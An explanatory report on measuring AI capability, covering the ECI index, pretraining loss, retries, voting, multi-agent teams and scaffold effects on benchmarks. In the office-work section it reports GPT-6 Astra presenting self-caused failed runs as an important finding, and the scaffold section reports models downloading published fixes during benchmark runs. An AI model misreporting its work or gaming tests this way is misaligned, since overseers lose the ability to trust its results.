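By October 2026, according to Mantell and Stewart, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead at 169, 19 points above GPT-5, released 14 months earlier. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 168, and Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon scored 166. In November, Epoch's newsletter put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, a record that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied soon afterwards.

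Gaps of two or three points mean little, because the scores of existing models change as new results come in. GPT-6 Astra had 166 and Fable 5.1 had 164 in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, compared with 169 and 166 in the October newsletter. The overall score also doesn't show differences between fields. Lee gives Astra 170 in mathematics, a record at the time, but only 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 had 167. Someone choosing a model for a programming agent would have done better to use the software engineering scores than the overall ranking.

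In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) saw a similar pattern in GPT-6.2 Astra. The model came first overall on their benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as finance, law and chip design, but was weak at software engineering.

Predicting the index from a release date is also difficult because the trend has changed speed. In Epoch AI's April 2026 analysis, two straight lines fitted the ECI best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

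The change also came at different times for different companies. In the forum thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began improving faster in 2024, while Anthropic's showed no change until late 2025. Each company's pace roughly doubled once. Some people attribute Anthropic's speed-up to AI helping with research, but nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning as OpenAI, a year later. If so, forecasters should not expect the pace to keep doubling.

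### Testing the index on office work

Epoch AI tested whether models with high scores could do its own employees' jobs. In the first test, in February 2026, the researcher Anson Ho gave AI some of his tasks, and it failed all of them. For a larger trial in October, Epoch chose 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and the design of research projects. Six models each tried every task once, without human help. They had about as much background information as a new employee would get, plus a workspace and a Google account.

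In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), graders judged models' work against the requirements that Epoch sets for its staff. The two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of these requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

The ECI roughly indicates how models will rank, but not whether their work will be good enough to use. Fable 5.1 and Astra, both near the top of the index, also led the trial, while openly available models struggled even with well-defined tasks. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which led the index in November, also fell short in Hong's later trial.

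The leading models did best at coding and data analysis and worst at tasks that required judgment. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart.

Hong and colleagues warn that a model that meets 65% of the requirements may be less than 65% of the way to automating the work, because models may meet the easy requirements first. Long tasks also have more requirements to meet. If a task had ten independent requirements and a model met each one 65% of the time, it would meet all ten only about 1% of the time. To meet all ten half the time, it would need to meet each one 93% of the time. Real requirements are not independent, but the example shows why work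 can stay unusable while its average quality rises, and then become usable quickly. Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task from the trial because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

### What pretraining loss can predict

Benchmarks eventually become too easy, so some researchers prefer a measure that does not depend on them. Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, a stage called *pretraining*. The model's *loss*, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A model that always gives the correct token a 50% probability has a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor has a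 loss of zero.

In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a sample of its own code. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes that AI companies use loss to compare models and set shared safety standards. The figures below are from the post, as reported in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each loss into the geometric mean probability the model gave to the correct token.

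| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

In the METR analysis *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At the new pace, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months.

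The new pace may not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. That would produce a steep drop and then slower progress again. The measurements are also in doubt. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, mentions that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, which could hide some improvement in the early years. The code sample is also small, and Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement.

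Even an accurate loss figure misses much of what makes a model a good agent. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. In METR's tests with the Inspect software, o3's time horizon was 13 times as long as GPT-4o's. The loss of OpenAI's models also changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years in which agents went from tasks of a few minutes to tasks of several hours.

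Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which includes Anthropic's own loss curve, says that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but does not reflect reinforcement learning. Agents can therefore improve enormously with almost no fall in loss. A model with lower loss does start its later training with better predictions. If two models then received equally good training in reasoning and tool use, the one with the lower loss would probably make the better agent, but the loss alone is not enough to predict how much better.

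Loss also cannot serve as the error rate in LeCun's formula, because many tokens that differ from the sample text are harmless. Loss is an average over all tokens, so it could fall because a model predicts formatting better, even if the model is no more reliable on the few choices that decide whether a task succeeds.

The ECI shows no change as sharp as the recent drop in loss. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesized in December that models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens. This would fit how the two are measured, since the ECI covers models that can reason at length, while Pachocki notes that written reasoning does not lower the loss.

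### No scale with equal units

Statements such as "progress has doubled in speed" assume that a one-point gain means the same increase in ability everywhere on the scale. Lewis argues that no measure of AI ability has this property. On the ECI, the gaps between models depend on the logistic curve used to fit the scores. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model that scores 27% is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty and a model that scores 88% is two units above it, so they are three units apart. Other S-shaped curves can fit the same scores about as well and would give different gaps.

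Time horizons have the same problem. On a logarithmic scale, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, released less than three months apart, is little more than one doubling. If ability grew in proportion to the time horizon, that step would exceed all earlier progress in AI.

Lewis also worries that benchmarks and models influence each other, because people design new tests to separate current models and developers train their models to do well on those tests. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, suspects that this may push capability indexes towards straight lines. METR's chart of Anthropic's models showed progress roughly doubling in speed. When dprkay redrew it with a one-time jump at the arrival of the larger Mythos models, the later trend was only 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one. The same data can therefore support either a large acceleration or a one-time jump plus a smaller acceleration.

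The objection matters less for rankings, since a model that scores higher on most benchmarks is probably better. It also matters little for predictions within the range of existing data, because refitting the link function would compensate for stretching part of the ability scale and give nearly the same benchmark scores. It matters more for extrapolation, because a trend that is straight on one scale can curve on another, and the two lead to different forecasts.

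### How forecasts have erred

In January, Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Extending the trend since 2019 would have given somewhat less than 20 hours. After seeing the results for Opus 4.6, Cotra raised the forecast to more than 100 hours for the kind of software task METR was then using.

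METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to the forecast Cotra had abandoned. METR had moved to harder tasks by then, so the figure does not show that the revision was wrong. Even in March, Cotra thought agents could already manage more than 100 hours of human work when the instructions were extremely precise, as in writing a C compiler.

Other forecasts were too high, such as the *AI 2027* curve for 80% time horizons and, by a small margin, Pimpale and colleagues' high forecast for SWE-bench Verified.

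The choice of what to forecast can matter as much as the estimated speed of progress. Pimpale and colleagues expected agents to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified in March 2026 with the best scaffolds and in January 2028 with a simple one, using the same trend in the underlying models for both forecasts.

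## Buying reliability with more attempts, votes and agents

Someone limited to a given model can still run it more times, by retrying failed work, taking a vote among several answers, or giving the job to a team of agents. How much this improves reliability depends on where in the task the extra runs go and whether anyone can tell a right result from a wrong one.

### The cost of starting over

If an agent gets each segment of a ten-segment task right half the time, all ten succeed in only one attempt out of 1,024 on average. An agent that learns only at the end of each attempt whether the result is right therefore needs about 10,240 segment runs. If it learns of each failure at once but has to start again from the beginning, it needs 2,046, because most attempts end early. If it also saves its work after every correct segment, it has to repeat only the segment that failed. Each segment then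 takes two runs on average, and the whole task takes 20.

If a task has n segments that each succeed with probability q, an agent needs n/q^n segment-runs on average when it repeats the whole task after a failure, and n/q when it repeats only the failed segment. The total grows exponentially with the length of the task when the agent repeats everything, but only linearly when it repeats single segments. Checking and saving every few segments falls in between. With ten segments and q = 1/2, the total is 40 segment-runs if the agent checks and saves after every second segment, and 320 if it does so after every fifth.

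Checking attempts can take more resources than running them. Suppose a person can check a segment in a fifth of the time it takes to do it by hand. The 20 checks then take as long as doing four segments by hand, which is still less time than doing all ten. Checking 1,024 complete ten-segment attempts would take as long as doing 2,048 segments by hand.

The arithmetic assumes that each new attempt is as likely to succeed as the last, which is too optimistic for many tasks. If all of Vrdoljak and colleagues' programming tasks had been equally hard for Claude Opus 5.5, it would have solved 79% of them at least once in five runs, instead of the actual 47%. GPT-6 Astra would have solved 74% instead of 36%.

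### When the verifier passes wrong results

Suppose a verifier passes every right result but also a share f of the wrong ones. If an agent keeps trying until something passes, the result is right with probability

q / (q + f(1 − q))

This formula doesn't include the number of attempts, so allowing more attempts cannot raise the probability. The table applies the formula to the ten-segment task.

| Wrong results that pass | Right in the end, checking only the finished task | Right in the end, checking every segment |
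|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 49% | 99% |
| 1% | 9% | 91% |
| 10% | 1% | 39% |

Checking the finished task works so badly because correct results are rare. If the check passes 1% of wrong results, the agent stops after about 90 attempts, usually on a wrong result. The comparison assumes that segments are as easy to check as finished work, but good tests may not exist yet for a half-built program.

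Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this problem on short programming tasks. They drew at least 200 solutions per task from each model, kept those that passed the benchmark's ordinary tests, and ran a much larger set of hidden tests on them. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the ordinary tests but failed the hidden ones. Much of the difference came from tasks with poor ordinary tests.

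If some wrong programs pass the check, a weak model may never match a stronger one. Suppose the weak model is right 30% of the time and 10% of its wrong programs pass. Then 81% of its accepted programs are right, so a model that gets 85% right on the first attempt beats it, no matter how many times the weak model tries.

Stroebl and colleagues also assigned a penalty to each wrong program that passed. If a right program earns 1 point and a wrong one loses c points, another attempt is worthwhile only when a passing program has a better than c/(1 + c) chance of being right, which is 80% when c is 4. Easy tasks pass early, so the tasks that remain after several attempts are the ones where a passing program is least likely to be right. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even with free computing, and for some weak models it was zero.

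These results are for 2024 models on small functions, but mathematics shows a similar pattern. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), some solutions passed an automatic check but failed a manual one. The gap between the two pass rates persisted with more samples and was wider on harder problems. Formal proofs avoid this problem because a proof checker accepts no false proof, so extra attempts use more computing but don't add false positives.

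### A million steps by vote

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used agreement between answers in place of a verifier. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a wrong move. The models had no tools because the aim was to see whether they could carry out such a long sequence themselves.

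MAKER first splits the task into single moves. Each call gives the model the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The strategy alternates between moving the smallest disk one peg clockwise and making the only legal move that leaves that disk in place. The model returns one move and the resulting position. The next call includes both but no earlier history, so the context stays short.

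MAKER then requests the same move repeatedly until one answer has k more votes than any other. Two replies count as the same answer only if both the move and the resulting position match. The software discards any reply that is malformed or longer than 750 tokens and requests another.

To calculate how well the vote works, let the right answer receive each vote with probability p. In the worst case, a single wrong answer receives all the others. If p is above one half,

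P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The formula follows from a symmetry. Swapping every vote in a sequence that ends with the right answer k ahead gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The original has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the swapped sequence. This ratio is the same for every such pair, so the right answer is also (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely to win as the wrong one.

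With p = 0.9 and k = 8, the odds in favour of the right answer are 9^8 to 1, or about 43 million to 1. The probability that a million steps all succeed is then 0.98.

| Required lead, with p = 0.9 | Wrong decisions | Chance that a million steps all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | practically zero |
| 6 | 1 in 530,000 | 15% |
| 7 | 1 in 4.8 million | 81% |
| 8 | 1 in 43 million | 98% |

Each extra vote in the required lead makes wrong decisions nine times rarer, so a task nine times as long needs a lead only one vote larger. A step takes about k/(2p − 1) votes on average. In this example that is ten votes per step, or ten million calls for the whole task. The number of votes rises steeply as p approaches one half. With p = 0.6, the same reliability requires a lead of 44 and about 220 votes per step.

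The cost also rises steeply if each call has to make several moves, because the replies then have to agree on all of them. Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula implies that, with p = 0.9, ten moves per call would more than double the cost and a hundred would multiply it by tens of thousands.

Before the full run, the researchers tested several models on a sample of moves. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without reasoning training, made errors about as often as more advanced reasoning models and had the lowest expected cost of the commercial models. They estimated that it saved thousands of dollars over the alternatives. The openly available GPT-OSS-20B would have been even cheaper, but they found the service that ran it less dependable. With GPT-4.1-mini, a 95% chance of a perfect run required the winning answer to lead by only three votes, but this still meant more than three million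 calls.

### What the vote depends on

Meyerson and colleagues supplied both the strategy and the division into steps. Someone fixing a bug starts with neither. Two correct edits may also differ in wording, so a simple vote count would treat them as competing answers. In a smaller experiment, the models had to divide the work themselves. One group of agents proposed ways to split a multiplication into simpler parts, others voted on the proposals, and the process repeated on each part. With enough votes, GPT-4.1-mini multiplied five-digit numbers perfectly and six-digit numbers with 95% accuracy. But most projects, unlike multiplication, have no textbook method for splitting them up.

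Voting also works only if the right answer is the most likely one. Suppose the model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one move. With a required lead of eight votes, the right answer then wins only 4% of the time, so one such move is enough to make a million-move run fail. Requiring a larger lead makes the right answer even less likely to win.

Pushkin and Abbé tried MAKER's voting rule on Checkers Jumping, the puzzle where models consistently get a few moves wrong. Extra votes did not help on those moves, because the replies converged on the same mistake. Different models struggle with largely different moves, so mixing models might help. If one model gets a move right 30% of the time and another 99%, votes drawn equally from both are right about 65% of the time, which is enough for voting to work.

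Even in the Towers of Hanoi, replies sometimes made the same error. Move 10,241 took 18 votes to settle. The third peg held disks from 14 at the bottom to 2 at the top, and several replies treated disk 14 as the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it. If errors were independent and had a rate of about one in a thousand, a move would almost never need this many votes. The wrong replies differed on the resulting position, which split their votes.

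Discarding suspicious replies reduced such shared errors. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two moves in the whole run. This happened on many more moves when software tried to repair malformed replies, and on fewer when it discarded them.

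Computer engineers faced a related problem in the days of vacuum tubes. In 1956, the mathematician John von Neumann published a method for building a reliable machine from unreliable parts. It replaces each wire with a bundle of wires that should all carry the same signal, and each component with many copies. Majority gates, which output the value that at least two of their three inputs share, then bring stray wires back into line. If each input is independently wrong with probability η and each gate fails with probability ε, the output is wrong with probability

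ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

If ε is 1%, the error rate on each wire settles at about 1.03%, however many layers of gates follow, and the majority value across a large bundle of wires is almost always right. If ε is above one sixth, the error rate drifts to 50% and the signal is lost.

MAKER has an advantage over von Neumann's machine because ordinary software counts its votes and almost never miscounts. A system in which another model picks the winner is closer to von Neumann's case, since the judge can fail too. MAKER and von Neumann's machine both start from a known plan, a list of moves for the first and a circuit diagram for the second. Independent errors are harder to get from models than from vacuum tubes, which often burn out for unrelated reasons, because two calls to one model share its training and usually its prompt.

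*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar comparison to error-correcting codes, which add redundant data to a message so that the receiver can repair damage. Its theory covers missing answers and checks that are sound, but not debate between agents, whose messages can be persuasive but wrong.

Voting also gave only a marginal gain on the running-sum task. At each turn, Sinha and colleagues drew several direct answers from Gemma 3 12B, using as many tokens in total as one answer with written reasoning, and kept the most common. With voting, the model still did not match a larger model that answered directly, let alone its own performance with written reasoning. Sinha and colleagues had considered whether larger models are more reliable because redundant internal circuits average out errors, but averaging over outputs did not reproduce the benefit. The votes may have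 shared too many errors, since all came from the same model with the same history in context.

### What agents gain by talking to each other

In a debate, several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Debates often beat a single answer from the same model. But they use far more *test-time compute*, the computing done while a model works on a task, so a fair test gives the single agent the same amount.

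Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reviewed nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a multi-agent system beat a single answer from one model. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the multi-agent system was compared with repeated sampling from one model instead. Across all comparisons with sampled or budget-matched baselines, the multi-agent systems scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average.

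In one of the nine studies, Choi and colleagues found that the gain came from voting. Averaged over 14 model-benchmark pairs, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time. A simple vote among five agents' first answers raised accuracy to 74.7%, but it fell to 71.5% after the agents debated.

Even this comparison favours the debate, which uses more computing than five answers. With K agents and T rounds, and with each agent reading the others' latest answers, a debate uses as many tokens as

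KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

separate samples, where r is the answer's share of the tokens in one sample. For five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, that is 20 samples.

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) compared one model working alone with five multi-agent designs, including a debate and a planner that hands out subtasks. They gave each system the same number of reasoning tokens and tested it on questions whose answers require several linked facts. The single model was best or statistically tied for best at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which left almost no room to reason. With 500 tokens, a version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 38% of the hardest questions alone and 33% as a chain of agents. The results for Google's Gemini models are harder to interpret because a single call tended to stop reasoning well short of its budget.

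They explain the result with a theorem from information theory, the *data processing inequality*. If C is everything the single agent can read, Y is the right answer and M is a message computed from C, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A summary cannot contain more information about the answer than the material it summarises. The theorem guarantees only that the best possible reader of C does at least as well as the best possible reader of M. Real models overlook things in long or noisy contexts, so a team that filters the material may come out ahead, as Tran and Kiela acknowledge.

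When agents hold different evidence, their messages can add new information, but the agents must also share the right facts and combine them correctly. In an experiment by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi that split the evidence between agents, debate beat a set of separate samples that used less compute, but still scored below random guessing among the four answer choices.

### Teams on tasks with tools

Most of those studies used questions that a model can answer without acting. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that had to search, run programs or manipulate a simulated world. The enlarged 2026 version covers 260 combinations of model, team structure and benchmark, using nine models no newer than the GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 generation. Single agents and teams had the same tools and prompts and a matched budget.

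The table compares one agent with two kinds of team. In the first, a coordinator assigns work and checks the results. In the second, the agents work separately, and the software joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote.

| Kind of task | One agent | Team with a coordinator | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Office tasks with 16 tools | 63% | 62% | 56% |
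| Research on the web | 32% | 32% | 21% |
| Bug fixes | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Command-line work | 34% | 28% | 35% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 17% |

Financial analysis divides naturally among agents, since one can read regulatory news while another studies company filings and a third looks at operations. There is no such natural division in crafting a stone wall, which a single agent did in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone to the grid and making the wall. A coordinated team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although all three could already see the inventory. Because the token budget was fixed, their messages used up tokens they needed for the work.

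On average across all the benchmarks and team structures, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents. The scores for bug fixes and command-line work come from only 20 tasks per combination, so small differences in those scores are weak evidence.

Coordination also took more turns. A single agent took about 7 turns per task, a team with a coordinator 28, and a team that added direct exchanges between its members 44. Per token, the team with only a coordinator achieved about a third as many successes as the single agent. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that, in software development, the number of tokens per agent was lowest with about eight agents, while the total kept rising with every agent added. The paper did not measure whether larger teams were more likely to succeed.

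Teams can also spread errors. Kim and colleagues report error amplification factors of 17.2 for separate agents and 4.4 for coordinated teams. These factors estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, based on the tokens in the record of each run, rather than how much more often the agents failed. Separate agents failed on 63% of tasks and single agents on 53%, a ratio of about 1.2. When the analysis accounted for other features of the teams, the amplification factor by itself had no statistically significant effect on success.

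The coordinator caught some mistakes. Agents left out information they needed in 8% of cases under a coordinator, compared with 16% to 25% for single agents. But teams that had both a coordinator and direct exchanges between agents introduced new errors, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, at a rate of 12%.

### Stronger models leave less for a team to add

A simple model of debate shows why the benefit can shrink as models improve. Suppose that in each round, an agent with a wrong answer switches to the right one with probability a, and an agent with a right answer switches to a wrong one with probability b. As in the two-state model of recovery, accuracy moves towards a fixed level, a/(a + b). If a is 30% and b is 10%, that level is 75%, so debate raises the accuracy of a group that starts at 60% and lowers that of a group that starts at 85%. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi derives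 this level by assuming that both probabilities stay constant, whatever the other agents say. A stronger model might also be less likely to abandon a right answer, which would raise the level.

In Kim and colleagues' statistical model of agents with tools, adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. On the bug-fixing and command-line benchmarks, this rule correctly predicted whether adding agents would help for 15 of the 16 pairs of language model and benchmark.

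The exact figure is not very reliable. It comes from dividing one coefficient by another, and the first, the effect of the number of agents, was indistinguishable from zero. The second lost statistical significance in a stricter analysis that accounted for there being only six benchmarks. There are also exceptions on both sides of the line. Agents that debated improved the office tasks from 63% to 66%, well above the line, while a coordinator made command-line work worse at 34%, well below it.

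The best team size also depended on the model. With the older and weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash, performance peaked at seven agents. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, debating teams peaked earlier, and coordinated teams gained little beyond five agents. Coordinated teams that mixed strong and weak models did better when the strong models did the work than when a strong model coordinated weak ones.

Any such threshold would apply to a model's performance on a particular task, not its general ability. Claude Opus 4.5 already solved most of SWE-bench Verified, so a team could have added little there. Its successor, Opus 5.5, still falls short of full credit in most of its runs on Vrdoljak and colleagues' harder tasks, where a team could help if the work can be divided.

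## Changing the software around a fixed model

Retries, votes and teams all increase the number of calls to a model. A developer can also change the rest of the scaffold: the model's tools and instructions, what stays in its context, and what happens after an error. Estimates of how much these changes matter range from less than a percentage point to half of an agent's score. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what researchers compared.

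### What a fair test needs

Comparing scaffolds takes a grid, in which every model runs in every scaffold on the same tasks. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, divide the differences between scores in such a grid into three parts. In effect, they write each score as

score = overall average + model effect + scaffold effect + interaction

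The interaction is how much better or worse a pairing does than you would predict from its model and scaffold separately, and it can be large. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line tasks. Claude Opus 5 solved 57% of the tasks in a scaffold called OpenHands and 30% in a simpler one called Pi. GPT-6 Astra solved 49% in OpenHands and 60% in Pi. OpenHands is 8 points better on average across these two models, but 11 points worse for GPT-6 Astra.

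A grid also needs repeated runs, because the same agent gets different results from one run to the next. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) reran unchanged combinations of model and scaffold to compare this variation with the effect of switching scaffolds. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode (an open-source programming agent) and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a command line and little else. On 45 of the hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, switching the scaffold typically changed the result on 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning with nothing changed. If these changes are gains as often as losses, three runs of the same scaffold would show a gap of about 6 percentage points between the best and worst scores.

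Small test sets can hide real differences as well as produce false ones. Liu and Han would detect a true 12-point gap only about half the time with 45 tasks, but would detect a 5-point gap 80% of the time with 445.

Time limits, token limits and access to information must match too. In Liu and Han's early runs, which allowed web access, 71% of the attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix from GitHub. A scaffold with a better web tool could have scored higher without helping the model repair anything, so Liu and Han discarded the runs and blocked the network. The adapter, which is the code that connects a scaffold to the benchmark, can also affect scores. In a comparison they cite by Zheng and colleagues, one scaffold scored 19% with a minimal adapter and 73% with a complete one.

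### From half the score to almost nothing

The largest well-known gaps between scaffolds come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which runs models in more than one scaffold. Zhang and colleagues quote its results on a small subset of SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the tasks in SWE-agent, a scaffold for repairing software, and 34% in HAL's generalist scaffold. GPT-5's score fell from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini's fell by nearly 48 points. These gaps are too large to be explained by chance, even on a small test.

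Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller effect from changing the scaffold in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. They ran three openly available models in mini-SWE-agent, Pi and OpenCode on 642 programming tasks. Engineers had first corrected errors in the instructions and grading software, and discarded tasks with faulty tests. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for a weaker model, Inkling. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%.

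The scaffold had a larger effect on cost. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent and 1.3 million in Pi, though GLM-5.3 used about the same number in all three scaffolds. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) reports a fortyfold difference in token cost between scaffolds, but a difference of at most 8 points in success rate for each of the two models it tested. Spending more did not reliably improve results. On Terminal-Bench 4, GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 per task in Pi and $19.94 in DeepSeek's scaffold, yet its success rate was 8 points higher in Pi.

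Other grids cover work besides programming. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) uses research questions that require browsing and reading files. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses a mix of office and software tasks, and *PolyWorkBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses workplace tasks with documents in several languages.

| Tasks | Models × scaffolds | Gap between a model's best and worst scaffold, in points |
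|---|---|---|
| 642 programming tasks (SWE-Bench Pro V2) | 3 × 3 | 1 to 8 |
| 445 bug fixes (Liu and Han) | 4 × 3 | 2 to 9 |
| 100 bug fixes (Zhang and colleagues) | 3 × 3 | 9 to 13 |
| 274 office and software tasks (Harness-Bench) | 10 × 7 | 5 to 10 for nine models, 39 for one |
| 63 command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 4) | 5 × 4 | 6 to 27 |
| 67 multilingual workplace tasks (PolyWorkBench) | 8 × 4 | 1 to 23 |
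| 86 harder research questions (GAIA) | 5 × 3 | 6 to 28 |

### Why the grids disagree

The measured effect of changing the scaffold depends on which scaffolds are compared. HAL compared a specialised scaffold with a general one, while Dan and colleagues compared three that were all competent at programming. The effect relative to that of changing the model also depends on which models are compared. Zhang and colleagues argue that, among leading models of similar ability, the scaffold often matters more than the model. In their grid of models and scaffolds, changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a scaffold moved the score by 2.5 to 5 points.

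But they had chosen three models with nearly equal scores on a public leaderboard and three scaffolds designed to differ. The simplest scaffold had no retries or error recovery, while the fullest checked each step and could return to a saved state. The experiment is good evidence that these features help. It does little to show whether scaffolds generally matter more than models, because a much weaker third model would have reversed the comparison. In *Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark that Liu and Han discuss, scores varied by 16.8 points across twelve models in one scaffold, and by 4.9 points across five scaffolds with one model.

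Some large gaps between scaffolds come from a single default setting. Pi puts no time limit on a command unless the model sets one. In tests by Li, Zhou and colleagues, the final command never returned in 34 of the Pi runs. In one task, Kimi K3 had to move some text in an image and started an image editor without including a command to quit. In Pi, the run hung until the 40-minute deadline. In openJiuwen, another scaffold, the same command hung too, but a 300-second limit returned an error, and the model found the cause itself and finished in 11 minutes. GPT-6 Astra mostly avoided this problem because it set its own time limits on more than half of its commands.

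OpenHands stops a run when the model keeps repeating an identical failing action. This rule ended 55 runs, 48 of them because Kimi K3 repeatedly sent an edit command without the text to insert. A scaffold can therefore score badly with one model and well with another because only one of them repeats the kind of error that triggers the stop.

A fault in the scaffold may also affect only one kind of task. In Liu and Han's tests on 445 bug fixes, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds. The lower scores were associated with replies that hit a length limit, which OpenCode did not prompt the model to continue. On the tasks that Yao, Tan and colleagues used, the same model did better in OpenCode than in any of the six other scaffolds tested.

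Scores near the top of a scale also understate differences. Inkling's rise from 84.1% in Pi to 91.6% in OpenCode doubles its odds of success, as a rise from 41% to 59% would. The gaps Dan and colleagues found are therefore small partly because the tasks were easy for the models, though easy tasks also shrink the gaps between models.

Chance, by contrast, widens the gap between the best and worst scores, and widens it more when more scaffolds are compared. To see how much of the gain holds up on new tasks, Yao, Tan and colleagues picked the best scaffold for each model on some tasks and tested the choice on the rest. Compared with using one scaffold for all models, this raised the share of tasks completed in full by 2.5 to 2.7 points and changed the average score by less than 0.2. Someone choosing a scaffold from a small trial should expect a gain closer to these figures than to the gaps in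 the table.

### Models tuned to their maker's scaffold

Developers train models on runs recorded in particular scaffolds, so a model may have learned the tool names and conventions of one scaffold. Liu and Han cite an experiment by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models trained on one scaffold's runs lost up to 29 points in another, while the scores of models without that training varied far less. A difference in scores between two scaffolds can therefore reflect the model's familiarity with one of them rather than better design.

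Claude Opus 4.8 fits this pattern on PolyWorkBench, scoring 92% in Anthropic's Claude Code and 70% in OpenAI's Codex. However, a model does not always do best in its maker's own scaffold. In tests by Li, Zhou and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 did best in Claude Code on two benchmarks but scored 8 points higher in OpenHands on the third. GPT-6 Astra did not do best in Codex on any of the three. The researchers ran each task only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

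### Do stronger models gain less?

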